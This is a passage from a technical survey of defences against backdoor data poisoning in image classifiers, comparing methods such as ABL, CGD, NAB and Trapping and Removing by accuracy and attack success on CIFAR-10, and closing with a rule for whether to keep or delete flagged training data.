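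On CIFAR-10, with eight attacks and five runs of each, this method averaged 94.4% accuracy, the same as undefended training, and 1.8% attack success. DBD averaged 92.5% accuracy in the same tests, although it trained on every picture. The main comparison covers only defences that need no clean data, so it doesn't include ASD. Still, training on a well-chosen half of CIFAR-10 matched the accuracy of training on the full set, so the flagged pictures could add little on this dataset.

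## Other uses of the flagged subset: unlearning, relabelling and separate networks

Flagged pictures may add little accuracy, but they are the defender's best evidence about the backdoor because many of them show the trigger together with the attacker's label. DBD and ASD give up this evidence when they remove the labels, but other defences keep it. Some let the network learn the backdoor and then train the network to forget it, some confine the backdoor to a part that the defender later discards, and one plants a second backdoor to override the attacker's.

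### ABL: unlearning a small flagged subset

Li and colleagues based ABL on two observations. Networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, and most backdoors target a single class, so breaking the link between the trigger and that class disables the whole attack. In their tests of nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs for six of them.

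Picking out the lowest losses is still unreliable, because many clean pictures also become easy. After 20 epochs with the BadNets attack, only 26% of the 500 pictures with the lowest losses were poisoned. ABL therefore changes the loss for these first 20 epochs:

L₁ = average over all pictures of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and γ is 0.5. When the loss is above 0.5, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual, but when it is below 0.5, the sign is negative and training raises it. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of 61%, so the rule stops the network from becoming very confident on clean pictures. Li and colleagues explain that the rule doesn't hold back poisoned pictures in this way because their losses fall much faster. With the rule in place, the 500 pictures with the lowest losses were all poisoned.

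ABL flags these 500 pictures, or 1% of the training set. The network then trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs to recover its accuracy, and spends the last 20 epochs on unlearning:

L₂ = (average ℓ over the trusted subset) − (average ℓ over the flagged subset)

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on a flagged frog with the patch, which lowers the probability of "airplane". The formula averages the loss over each subset separately, so the 500 flagged pictures have as much total weight as the 49,500 trusted ones, and each flagged picture counts 99 times as much as a trusted one. At a 10% poison rate, the 4,500 poisoned pictures that ABL leaves in the trusted subset make up only one-eleventh of it, so unlearning the backdoor has about eleven times the weight of relearning it.

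This advantage shrinks to about two to one at a 50% poison rate and 1.4 to one at 70%. The results for some attacks fit this pattern. Between those two rates, Blend's success rate rose from 27% to 62% and Input-Aware's from 26% to 69%. BadNets stayed at 5% throughout, so the type of trigger matters too.

The same weighting makes wrongly flagging a clean picture more harmful. Suppose ABL flags a clear picture of a frog that the network labels "frog" with 90% probability. The picture has no trigger to forget, so the network can raise its loss only by getting worse at recognising frogs. The cross-entropy gradient grows as the probability of "frog" falls, and the loss has no upper limit. When Li and colleagues raised the flagged share towards 20%, attack success fell further, but so did clean accuracy. They found that shares below 5% worked reasonably well.

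Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 7.7%, though the Input-Aware attack still succeeded 18% of the time and the Blend attack 16%. Average accuracy was 84.8% with ABL and 83.6% without a defence. Only the defended networks were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which could explain the gain.

If the data contains no poison, ABL unlearns 500 clean pictures. Li and colleagues measured only a small drop in accuracy, from 89.1% to 88.4%. With the same type of network, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* found a drop from 91.2% to 70.4%. That paper tests a rival defence, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the harm depends heavily on the details of training.

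Li and colleagues also tried other ways of using the flagged pictures to defend against BadNets at a 10% poison rate. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Use of the flagged pictures | 1% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them and train a new network | 85.2% / 100% | 86.0% / 11.2% |
| Relabel them with a network trained on the rest | 83.9% / 100% | 84.4% / 21.3% |
| Shuffle their labels | 82.8% / 100% | 83.8% / 30.2% |
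| Unlearn them (ABL) | 86.1% / 3.0% | no separate result |

Deletion was bound to fail in the first column because 4,500 poisoned pictures remained in the training set. With 20% flagged, deletion matched ABL's accuracy and came much closer to it on security. The comparison shows that unlearning can work with a tiny flagged subset, but it does not show that unlearning beats deletion when the defender can find most of the poisoned pictures.

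### CGD: unlearning with CLIP's help

Unlearning teaches a network that a patched frog is not an airplane, but not that it is a frog. In CGD, Xu and colleagues get the missing answer from CLIP, the outside image-text model. They also use CLIP to split the data, with two scores for each picture x and its given label y:

- s(CLIP) = −log p(y|x) according to CLIP
- s(model) = −log p(y|x) according to a network trained on the suspect data for five epochs

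A high CLIP score means that the label doesn't seem to fit the picture. A low model score means that the network learned the label unusually fast. CGD converts both scores into percentile ranks from 0 to 1 and forms three sets:

| Set | Rule |
|---|---|
| Clean | CLIP rank at most 0.8 **and** model rank at least 0.2 |
| Triggered | CLIP rank above 0.9 **or** model rank below 0.1 |
| Mixed | everything else |

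Either the network's loss or the CLIP score can catch a patched frog labelled "airplane". In a clean-label attack, a patched airplane has a correct label, so the CLIP score doesn't flag it, but the network's low loss can reveal it. In a clean-image attack, the network's loss may look normal, so the false label has to be detected with the CLIP score.

The triggered set contains between 10% and 20% of the data, whatever the poison rate. At the 5% rate used for most of the tests, at least half of the set is clean. These clean pictures include some that are difficult for CLIP and others that are very easy for the network.

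CGD then fine-tunes the backdoored network with three losses:

- Relearning: L(re) = −Σ log p(y|x), over the clean set
- Unlearning: L(un) = Σ log(p(y|x) + ε), over the triggered set
- Distillation: L(dis) = Σ KL(q ‖ p), over the triggered set

L = L(re) + 0.025 · L(un) + 0.0005 · L(dis)

The constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), where q is CLIP's list of class probabilities and p is the network's. It is zero when the two lists match, so this term trains the network to copy CLIP. For a patched frog image, unlearning lowers the probability of "airplane" and distillation raises the probability of "frog". This training does not use the mixed set.

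Xu and colleagues tested the losses in different combinations, averaged over several types of attack on CIFAR-10:

| Losses used | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Unlearning | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Distillation | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Relearning and unlearning | 93.0% | 53.5% |
| Relearning and distillation | 92.9% | 13.5% |
| All three | 93.1% | 0.1% |

Distillation provides most of the protection, but it needs relearning to preserve accuracy. The first row is not a fair test of deletion because it starts from a network that already has the backdoor. A new network trained only on the clean set would have had much less exposure to the backdoor.

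In the main test, CGD averaged 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.2% attack success over eleven attacks, compared with 91.7% and 97.2% without a defence. Splitting the data and fine-tuning took under three minutes once the suspect network was ready. Attacks designed to evade one of the two scores succeeded at most 2.4% of the time.

CLIP doesn't need to be very accurate, but it does need to do clearly better than chance. Xu and colleagues added noise to its predictions on Tiny ImageNet until it was 7.5% accurate, which is fifteen times chance for 200 classes, and no attack they tried succeeded more than 5% of the time. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with ten classes, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely better than chance, and BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the range of colours, succeeded 100% of the time. Blend still failed on SVHN because the model score detected it without CLIP.

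CGD also still worked when CLIP had a backdoor with the same trigger and target class as the suspect data. But the trigger was the BadNets patch, which the model score can detect by itself. A subtler trigger shared by both models would be a harder test.

Xu and colleagues prove limits on how many poisoned images the split can miss and how many clean ones it can flag. The proof assumes that clean and poisoned scores separate well and that the scoring models are independent of the images they score. CGD trains its suspect network on the same data that the network scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover the method as they tested it.

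### The Victim and the Beneficiary

Zhu and colleagues get similar help without an outside model. They train one network, the Victim, to learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible, then use it to protect a second network, the Beneficiary, which the defender keeps.

The Victim trains on all the data for one epoch, then only on the pictures it classifies most confidently, meaning those with low prediction entropy. This makes it more confident about the trigger, so more poisoned pictures fall below the entropy cutoff. On CIFAR-10, the cutoff drops from 1 to 0.2 over three epochs, where 0 is the lowest entropy in the data and 1 is the highest.

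The Beneficiary spends 100 epochs on the trusted pictures, with their labels and the attention-based blending described earlier. For the next 100, it also trains on the flagged pictures and guesses their labels. The Victim's prediction corrects each guess:

corrected label = clip(guess − Victim's prediction, 0, 1)

The guess is a list with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for the others, and clipping turns negative numbers into zeros. These invented examples show the effect:

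| Flagged picture | Beneficiary's guess | Victim's probability for that class | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with the patch | airplane | 0.98 | 0.02 airplane |
| Frog with the patch | frog | 0.01 | 0.99 frog |
| Clean frog that the Victim hasn't learned | frog | 0.05 | 0.95 frog |
| Clean frog that the Victim has learned | frog | 0.90 | 0.10 frog |

A bad guess in the first row would have strengthened the backdoor, but with a label of 0.02 it has almost no effect on training. In the last row the guess is right, but the correction removes most of its value. Zhu and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because a network trained mainly on poison should misclassify most clean pictures. The complete method corrects the labels of trusted pictures in the same way, to weaken any poison the filter missed.

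On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate, attack success was at most 1.1% in all seven tests, with accuracy between 93.9% and 94.4%. Before the final 100 epochs, WaNet still succeeded 75% of the time and Input-Aware 76%. Accuracy against BadNets rose from 89.9% to 94.0% during those epochs, but the longer training and lower learning rate probably account for some of the gain.

The method showed weaknesses in later tests. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which has the same lead author, Zixuan Zhu, reports that two newer clean-label attacks, Narcissus and PCBA, succeeded against the method 25.6% and 13.4% of the time. On unpoisoned data, the defence lowered a smaller network's accuracy from 91.2% to 84.4%.

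### New labels and a defender's own trigger

A simpler way to use the flagged pictures is to relabel them and return them to the training set. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* compares each picture with its nearest neighbours, using features learned without labels. If a patched frog labelled "airplane" has mostly frogs around it, the filter rejects it. If the neighbours agree strongly enough, the picture is relabelled "frog" and returned. The threshold is the 80th percentile of agreement among the accepted pictures, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many pictures are poisoned. A correctly labelled patched frog is useful because its label contradicts those of the patched frogs that the filter missed.

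*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023) introduces the non-adversarial backdoor (NAB), in which the defender adds a trigger of their own. The defender flags 5% of the training set and predicts a new label for each flagged picture. If the new label differs from the given one, the defender replaces the given label and pastes a small black square, called a stamp, into the picture's top left corner. The other flagged pictures stay as they are. The network then trains on all the data in the usual way.

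A patched frog without the stamp is still labelled "airplane", while a patched frog with the stamp is now labelled "frog". The network learns both rules. At test time the defender stamps every picture, which overrides the attacker's trigger and should leave clean pictures unaffected. The attacker's backdoor remains in the network and is fully active whenever the stamp is left off.

Over five attacks on CIFAR-10, NAB averaged 92.4% clean accuracy and 0.5% attack success, compared with 94.0% and 99.5% without a defence. These tests used a label predictor trained on 2,500 images with verified labels. In a separate test on four attacks, NAB used new labels derived from self-supervised features, which required no verified data, and reached 93.6% accuracy and 0.7% attack success.

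Although the attack rarely succeeded, the network classified only 73% of triggered pictures correctly, partly because it had learned from imperfect new labels. Liu and colleagues therefore added a check that compares the network's predictions with and without the stamp and rejects the picture if they differ. The check rejected 94% of triggered pictures and 3% of clean ones. In total, 99.4% of triggered pictures were either rejected or classified correctly.

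Liu and colleagues also varied the share of data flagged and the poison rate. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success for BadNets, using a different detector from the main tests.

| Flagged share | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.5% / 1.0% | 94.0% / 8.8% | 94.2% / 62.0% | 93.9% / 78.7% |
| 5% | 94.5% / 0.8% | 94.0% / 0.6% | 93.3% / 1.2% | 93.2% / 1.3% |
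| 10% | 91.2% / 0.8% | 92.8% / 0.7% | 93.0% / 0.1% | 93.0% / 0.2% |

At a 10% poison rate, flagging 1% of the data was enough for ABL but not for NAB. ABL gives its flagged pictures extra weight, but NAB counts each stamped picture only once, so 500 of them cannot outweigh 4,500 pictures with the attacker's label. Flagging too much data lowers accuracy, because the defender stamps and mislabels more clean pictures.

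Accurate relabelling normally helps NAB, but it hurts against clean-label attacks. The correct new label for a patched airplane is "airplane", which matches the given label, so NAB does not stamp the picture. Liu and colleagues point out that NAB needs wrong new labels to break this kind of backdoor.

### Trapping and Removing

The methods above must all decide which pictures to treat as suspicious. Trapping and Removing (TR), which *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* introduced in August 2026, instead trains on every picture with its given label and never forms a flagged subset. It adds a small side branch that runs from the input to the final classifier, parallel to the main network. A shallow branch learns a simple trigger faster than it learns to recognise animals, so it can learn the backdoor in place of the main network. The defender deletes the branch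 after training. Denoised Product-of-Experts, a defence for text classifiers, uses a small model in a similar way.

During training, TR combines the two branches' predictions for each picture:

P = w(main) · P(main) + w(side) · P(side)

w(main) = H(main) / [H(main) + H(side)]

w(side) = 1 − w(main)

H is the entropy of a branch's prediction, so the less certain branch gets more weight. This helps with clean pictures because the side branch learns some easy ones early, and the extra weight on the main branch gives it a chance to learn them too. But the rule initially weakens the defense against poisoned pictures. The side branch soon classifies a patched frog as an airplane with high confidence, so most of the weight goes to the main branch, which could then learn the trigger.

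Four extra losses prevent this. Two push the branches' features and predictions apart. A third keeps each branch's features away from the other branch's average features for the same label in the previous epoch, and the fourth ties the side branch's features to its own earlier ones. Once the side branch predicts "airplane" for a patched frog, the main branch has to predict something else. The main branch eventually becomes even more confident in its own prediction, and the weight moves to the side branch.

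TR can stop an attack and still misclassify the triggered picture. In one example from the paper, the main branch assigned a poisoned picture, with almost complete confidence, to a class that was neither the target nor the true one.

The four losses and the entropy-based weights were both necessary. Without the four losses, five attacks succeeded 90.8% of the time on average. With all four, the average was 0.5%, and leaving out any one raised it to at least 30%. In a BadNets test, fixed equal weights blocked the attack but reduced accuracy to 82.2%. Giving the main branch a fixed 90% of the weight raised accuracy to 88.7%, but the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time. With entropy-based weights, accuracy was 89.9% and no attacks succeeded.

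Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, TR averaged 93.4% accuracy and 0.4% attack success, while undefended networks averaged 94.5% on both. With a smaller network and clean data, TR reached 90.4% accuracy, less than a percentage point below ordinary training. It took about a quarter longer to train.

With TR, accuracy fell more in the target class than on average. It was 84.4%, compared with 90.8% for a network trained on clean data, and no other class lost as much as three points. Early in training, the side branch starts to predict "airplane" for almost every picture, so the training losses also push the main branch away from the right answer for real airplanes. The main branch recovers because its predictions are less confident and it therefore keeps more of the weight, but the recovery appears to be incomplete.

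TR is also sensitive to the size of the side branch. WaNet succeeded 1.3% of the time when the branch had two blocks of layers, 81.7% with one block and 80.4% with three. Input-Aware showed a similar pattern. A branch that is too small cannot capture these triggers reliably. One that is too large captures them but makes such confident predictions that the main branch keeps most of the weight and learns them too. The paper gives a rule for choosing the size and suggests adjusting it for new attacks, but a defender without the trigger wouldn't know that an adjustment was needed.

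### Clean pictures flagged and poisoned pictures missed

Each kind of mistake in the split has different consequences for the defender under these methods than under deletion. TR has no flagged subset, so its row describes pictures that end up in the wrong branch.

| Method | Clean picture wrongly flagged | Poisoned picture missed |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | The network unlearns a correct label | It strengthens the backdoor, but unlearning usually outweighs it |
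| CGD | Unlearning lowers the correct label, and CLIP may restore it | It has no effect in the mixed set, but strengthens the backdoor in the clean set |
| Victim and Beneficiary | The picture gets a guessed label, which the Victim may weaken | The Victim removes most of the false label if it recognises the trigger |
| NAB | Nothing changes if the new label is right, but otherwise the network learns a wrong label for a stamped picture | It strengthens the attacker's backdoor, which the stamp may still override |
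| TR | The main branch may fail to learn the picture | The main branch may learn the trigger and keep it after the defender deletes the side branch |

ABL tolerates missed poison best, but wrongly flagged pictures harm it most directly. NAB also works with low recall, within limits, and accurate relabelling protects it from poor precision. CGD can tolerate many false alarms as long as CLIP performs well on the task, but its relearning step needs a clean set with very little poison.

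The Victim and Beneficiary method has some protection against both mistakes, but that protection depends entirely on one network, the Victim. If the Victim doesn't learn a trigger, it fails to flag the poisoned pictures and fails to correct their labels. This may have happened with Narcissus and PCBA.

A good split for one method can therefore be a bad one for another. HARVEY's flagged subset contained almost all the poisoned pictures, but about a third of the subset was clean. That is acceptable for deletion or for relabelling with a reliable predictor, but with ABL, about a third of the pictures being unlearned would have correct labels. A defender using HARVEY's scores with ABL would do better to flag only the few hundred most suspicious pictures.

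## Deciding whether to keep or delete the flagged data

HARVEY deletes its flagged pictures before the final training. To see what those pictures might have contributed, Zhao and Wressnegger kept the same split but replaced ordinary training on the trusted subset with MixMatch, which also trains on the flagged pictures but ignores their labels. They tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

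| Attack | Flagged pictures deleted | Flagged pictures kept without labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% / 0.56% | 92.4% / 0.07% |
| Blend | 93.4% / 0.58% | 94.1% / 0.22% |
| Input-Aware | 93.1% / 0.77% | 92.9% / 0.16% |
| WaNet | 93.6% / 1.22% | 92.4% / 0.48% |
| Average | 93.3% / 0.78% | 92.9% / 0.23% |

Accuracy rose against Blend and fell against the other three attacks, by at most 1.1 points. There is only one result per attack, so these changes could be ordinary variation between training runs. Attack success fell for all four attacks, but the average drop of 0.55 points is about 50 of the 9,000 triggered test pictures. Even a clean network has an attack success rate of about 0.7%, so little was left to reduce after deletion.

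MixMatch took six times as long as ordinary training. If this applies only to the final training, which normally takes 0.42 of HARVEY's 0.95 hours, the whole defence would take about three hours. Huang and colleagues report that MixMatch takes only about twice as long as ordinary training, so the slowdown depends on the settings.

MixMatch also alters and blends the pictures, so this test changes the training method as well as the data. Still, the results give no sign that deletion lowered HARVEY's accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, where Zhao and Wressnegger tested only deletion, HARVEY averaged 57.1% accuracy and undefended networks averaged 57.0%.

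### Counting the deleted pictures

HARVEY can afford to delete its flagged pictures because few of them are clean. If a training set contains P poisoned pictures, precision and recall give the numbers on each side of the split:

- poisoned pictures flagged = P × recall
- all pictures flagged = (P × recall) / precision
- poisoned pictures missed = P × (1 − recall)

The table applies these formulas to Zhao and Wressnegger's measurements for WaNet, with 5,000 poisoned pictures among 50,000.

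| | HARVEY | DBD's half-and-half cut |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67.37% | 17.17% |
| Recall | 98.54% | 85.84% |
| Poisoned pictures flagged | 5,000 × 0.9854 = 4,927 | 5,000 × 0.8584 = 4,292 |
| All pictures flagged | 4,927 / 0.6737 = 7,313 | 4,292 / 0.1717 = 24,997 |
| Clean pictures flagged | 7,313 − 4,927 = 2,386 | 24,997 − 4,292 = 20,705 |
| Poisoned pictures missed | 73 | 708 |

Deleting HARVEY's flagged subset would remove 5% of the 45,000 clean pictures. Deleting DBD's flagged half would remove 46% of them and still leave 708 poisoned pictures in the trusted half. DBD trains on its flagged half without labels, which keeps the clean pictures in use but doesn't correct the false labels in the trusted half. In this test, DBD reached 93.0% accuracy, and the WaNet attack still succeeded 15.3% of the time.

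Huang and colleagues measured a much better split when they tested DBD themselves. At a 5% poison rate, the trusted half contained only 38 poisoned pictures under the WaNet attack and 8 under BadNets. Deleting the other half would then have been fairly safe, but it would still have removed about 22,500 clean pictures.

### Which clean pictures the defender loses

The harm from deletion also depends on which clean pictures are lost. Huang and colleagues deleted the pictures flagged by two older detectors, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, and trained new networks on the rest. Spectral Signatures removes a fixed number of statistical outliers from each class. Activation Clustering groups pictures by the network's internal responses to them and removes suspicious groups. Undefended networks were 94% to 95% accurate.

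| Detector and attack | Pictures deleted | Poisoned pictures left | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures, BadNets | 15,000 | 1,186 of 2,500 | 93.3% | 100% |
| Spectral Signatures, label-consistent | 15,000 | 1,115 of 1,250 | 92.9% | 99.9% |
| Activation Clustering, BadNets | 7,500 | 0 of 2,500 | 85.9% | 0% |
| Activation Clustering, Blend | 12,214 | 0 of 2,500 | 77.2% | 0% |
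| Activation Clustering, label-consistent | 10,002 | 1,250 of 1,250 | 76.0% | 99.8% |

Spectral Signatures deleted the most pictures, but accuracy fell by less than two points because it deleted equal numbers from every class. Activation Clustering seems to have deleted entire classes. In the BadNets test, it deleted about 7,500 pictures, the same number that had the target label. Accuracy fell by nine points, close to the roughly ten points a network loses when trained without one of the ten classes. In the label-consistent test, it deleted the equivalent of two classes, and accuracy fell by about 19 points.

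If so, the two 0% attack success rates are misleading. A network trained without examples of the target class does not learn to predict it, with or without a trigger. A defender can check for this by counting how many pictures would remain under each label, which doesn't require knowing which pictures are poisoned.

Deletion also hurts accuracy more when the attacker has poisoned more of the data, because even a perfect detector then removes more pictures. At a 20% poison rate, HARVEY's accuracy was 92.1% against BadNets, 91.2% against Input-Aware and 89.6% against both Blend and WaNet. ASD, which keeps its flagged pictures without labels, reached 93.2% to 93.8% against BadNets, Blend and WaNet at that rate. ASD splits the data differently and starts from 100 clean pictures, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that keeping flagged pictures is more useful when there are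 many of them. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY with MixMatch only at a 10% poison rate.

### The same choice in other defences

In the Victim and Beneficiary tests, adding the flagged pictures raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. Part of this gain made up for accuracy lost when Zhu and colleagues blended the trusted pictures to weaken missed triggers. Blending lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 92.5%. Adding the flagged pictures then raised it to 94.1%, only 0.6 points above ordinary training on the trusted subset.

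The effect on security was larger because the filter had missed more poison. Adding the flagged pictures nearly eliminated the WaNet backdoor and weakened the Input-Aware one. HARVEY had left almost no backdoor, so adding its flagged pictures could not improve security as much.

Both versions used the same filter, though the Victim kept redrawing the split during training. The version that kept the flagged pictures also added a semi-supervised stage, so the training method changed too. The earlier tests of DBD and ABL also don't show whether keeping flagged data works better than deleting it. The DBD test also changed which layers the defender trained. The ABL test held the flagged 1% fixed, but that was too few pictures for deletion to work.

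### Adversarial training on the remaining data

A defender who deletes the flagged pictures can also change how the network trains on the rest, so that it doesn't learn the poison the detector missed. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) do this with adversarial training in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Their method, A-ABL, first trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs. It then searches for small changes to each picture that would change the network's prediction, altering every colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

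Most clean pictures are easy to push into another class this way, but the model usually still labels a frog with a solid patch "airplane" because the patch is a strong signal. A-ABL deletes the pictures whose class is hard to change. It automatically sets the cutoff at the point that best separates high losses from low ones.

Faint triggers such as Blend don't resist the change, so most of those pictures remain. A-ABL then trains a new network to minimise

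average over the remaining pictures of max ℓ(x + δ, y)

where δ can change each colour value by up to 8. Training on these worst-case changes keeps the network from relying on a faint trigger.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. SSBA is an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each picture.

| Attack | Poison rate after deletion | Ordinary training on the rest | Adversarial training on the rest | Adversarial training on all data |
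|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 93.3% / 4.5% | 83.6% / 1.3% | 83.7% / 100% |
| Trojan | 0.06% | 93.8% / 1.6% | 83.3% / 1.4% | 83.6% / 100% |
| Label-consistent | 0.00% | 93.7% / 0.6% | 84.0% / 0.6% | 84.7% / 100% |
| Input-Aware | 0.32% | 93.2% / 99.9% | 83.5% / 6.9% | 83.8% / 99.8% |
| Blend | 10.04% | 93.8% / 100% | 82.7% / 2.6% | 82.8% / 3.4% |
| SSBA | 10.49% | 93.9% / 100% | 82.9% / 4.9% | 83.5% / 7.6% |
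| WaNet | 11.52% | 93.4% / 98.6% | 80.3% / 3.3% | 81.8% / 3.6% |

Deleting the flagged data barely affects the faint triggers, and adversarial training on all the data doesn't stop the strong ones. Combining the two keeps every attack's success rate below 7%.

Deleting the flagged data can fail even when the split misses few poisoned pictures. With Input-Aware, the split caught 97% of the poison but missed about 130 pictures, which made up 0.32% of the remaining data. Ordinary training on that data still produced a backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time. With BadNets, about 54 missed pictures gave an attack success rate of 4.5%.

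Compared with ordinary training on the same pictures, adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 93.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.5% to 41.7% on Tiny ImageNet. However, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified about 47% of pictures correctly even when an attacker altered the pictures to cause errors. A defender who needs that protection would lose most of this accuracy anyway, but the method is a poor choice for one who only wants to remove a backdoor. It also works less well when there is more poison. At a 20% poison rate, the WaNet attack succeeded 14.3% of the time, and accuracy was 72.2%.

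D-ST divides the data into trusted, uncertain and flagged groups. In the same paper, Zhao and Wressnegger compared adversarial training with and without the uncertain group, changing only the pictures. For Blend on CIFAR-10, the trusted group was about a third of the data, and training on it alone gave 45.7% accuracy and 11.2% attack success. Adding the uncertain pictures, with their labels, raised accuracy to 82.4% and lowered attack success to 6.0%, although the poison rate rose from 0.4% to 7.8%. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, accuracy against Blend rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while attack success rose from 1.5% to 3.6%.

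Keeping flagged images with their labels is reasonable here only because adversarial training suppresses this type of trigger. Under a BadNets attack, keeping them could restore the backdoor.

### Training on a small core

The 2026 method that averages prediction entropy over 40 epochs deletes nearly half of the training set. It adapts coreset selection, which was originally meant to save computing time by finding a small part of a dataset that can train a network almost as well as the whole.

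Zhao and Wressnegger first tried existing selection rules on CIFAR-10 with 5% Blend poison. Rules that favour pictures with high uncertainty or high loss selected less poison than random selection would have, even though they weren't designed as defences. A network quickly becomes confident about triggered pictures, so these rules rank further examples as uninformative. A rule meant to cover every region of the data is more dangerous, because it may select poisoned pictures to represent their region.

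Most existing rules still let in enough poison for the attack to work. The best was EL2N, which measures the distance between the network's prediction and the given label over several epochs. It reduced attack success to between 2% and 6%. When scores came from a single epoch, the amount of poison in the selected set varied widely from one epoch to the next. The new method averages entropy over many epochs because this gave steadier results.

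The method also chooses the size of the core from the data. During a warm-up, it calculates the average entropy of the pictures that the network classifies correctly, then counts the pictures whose average entropy is higher. This count sets the size of the core. After further training, the method fills the core with the pictures with the highest average entropy.

The effect of losing a clean picture may therefore depend on how difficult the picture is. DBD treats the half of the data with the lowest losses as trusted, and these are mostly easy pictures, whereas the core consists mainly of pictures that are difficult for the network. The core can leave out thousands of clear pictures of frogs because the network learns little from seeing more of them. This would explain how training on the core could match the accuracy of undefended training.

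The method might work less well on data that also contains accidental label errors, because the network can stay uncertain about mislabeled examples, which then end up in the core. It also doesn't balance the classes, which helps keep out poisoned examples with the target label but could leave too few real examples of that class.

### Using the trusted subset to repair a network

Deleting the flagged pictures can also allow other defences. Many methods repair a backdoored network with a small clean dataset, typically 5% the size of the training set (2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10). Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate and then retrains the network. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons that appear sensitive to triggers.

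Xu and colleagues ran defences of this kind on the clean set that CGD had filtered from poisoned data, and report that the results could be better than with a genuinely clean 5% of the training set. One likely reason is that the filtered set is larger. CGD's rule accepts 60% to 80% of the training set, so on CIFAR-10 these defences would have 30,000 to 40,000 pictures instead of 2,500.

The usual version of such a defence can be a weak baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Fine-Pruning with clean pictures still left an average attack success rate of 11% over seven attacks, and 38% for SIG. Retraining on CGD's clean set without removing any neurons would probably do little, since CGD's relearning step alone left attack success at 86%. For a defender who already has CGD's split, there is stronger evidence for CGD's own unlearning and distillation steps.

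### A rule for deciding

Whether to keep or delete the flagged data depends mainly on how many poisoned pictures the detector misses and how many clean ones it flags. The number it can safely miss varies by attack. HARVEY missed 73 WaNet pictures without serious harm, but about 130 Input-Aware pictures defeated ordinary training, and Li and colleagues found that 50 could be enough for some attacks. For a dataset like CIFAR-10, 50 missed pictures is therefore a rough upper limit.

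A defender can tolerate more mistakes with clean pictures. Against the Trojan attack, A-ABL's split removed about 15% of the clean data, and ordinary training on the rest still reached 93.8% accuracy. The table shows what these two limits require of a detector when there are 50,000 training pictures.

| | 1% poison rate | 10% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall needed to miss at most 50 poisoned pictures | 90% | 99% |
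| Precision needed to lose at most 15% of clean pictures | 6% | 42% |

If a detector meets both requirements and every class keeps enough examples, the defender should delete the flagged pictures and train normally. Keeping them would take two to six times as much training, with no reliable gain in accuracy.

If recall is high enough but precision is too low, the defender should keep the flagged pictures without their labels. When that takes too much computing time, selecting a core of difficult pictures is the better way to delete data.

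If recall is too low, ordinary training on the trusted subset is unsafe, even with a precise detector. Adding the flagged pictures without labels may weaken the backdoor, but it didn't stop the Input-Aware attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The defender needs a better detector or a method that acts on the missed poison, such as unlearning or the Victim's label corrections. Adversarial training is also an option if the defender can accept losing about ten points of accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate should use the stricter requirements for a 10% rate.

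## Measuring what the defence costs and what it protects against

Published results for the same defence can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of attacks against DBD was 17.0% in Gao and colleagues' paper on ASD, 73.0% in Zhao and Wressnegger's paper on HARVEY and 42.7% in Xu and colleagues' paper on CGD. For ABL, the averages in the same papers were 2.1%, 11.2% and 43.7%, respectively. For ASD, the average was 1.1% in its designers' own tests and 45.7% in the CGD paper.

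Arithmetic explains a little of this. The six results that Zhao and Wressnegger list for DBD average 68.8%, not 73.0%, and those for ABL average 11.9%. Differences in the tests explain part of the rest, and the remainder has no clear explanation.

### The same defence in three papers

The papers used similar networks but different attacks, amounts of poison and tuning.

| | ASD tests | HARVEY tests | CGD tests |
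|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Poison rate for most attacks | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of the target class altered by the label-consistent attack | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | PreActResNet18 |
| ABL's settings | best from a search | best of six values of γ | no search reported |

All three papers include the same five attacks, so their results can be compared one attack at a time. The figures are attack success rates.

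| Attack | DBD, ASD tests | DBD, HARVEY tests | DBD, CGD tests | ABL, ASD tests | ABL, HARVEY tests | ABL, CGD tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8% | 14.7% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Blend | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| WaNet | 0.0% | 15.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 55.8% | 81.2% |
| Input-Aware | 100.0% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 83.0% |
| Label-consistent | 0.1% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
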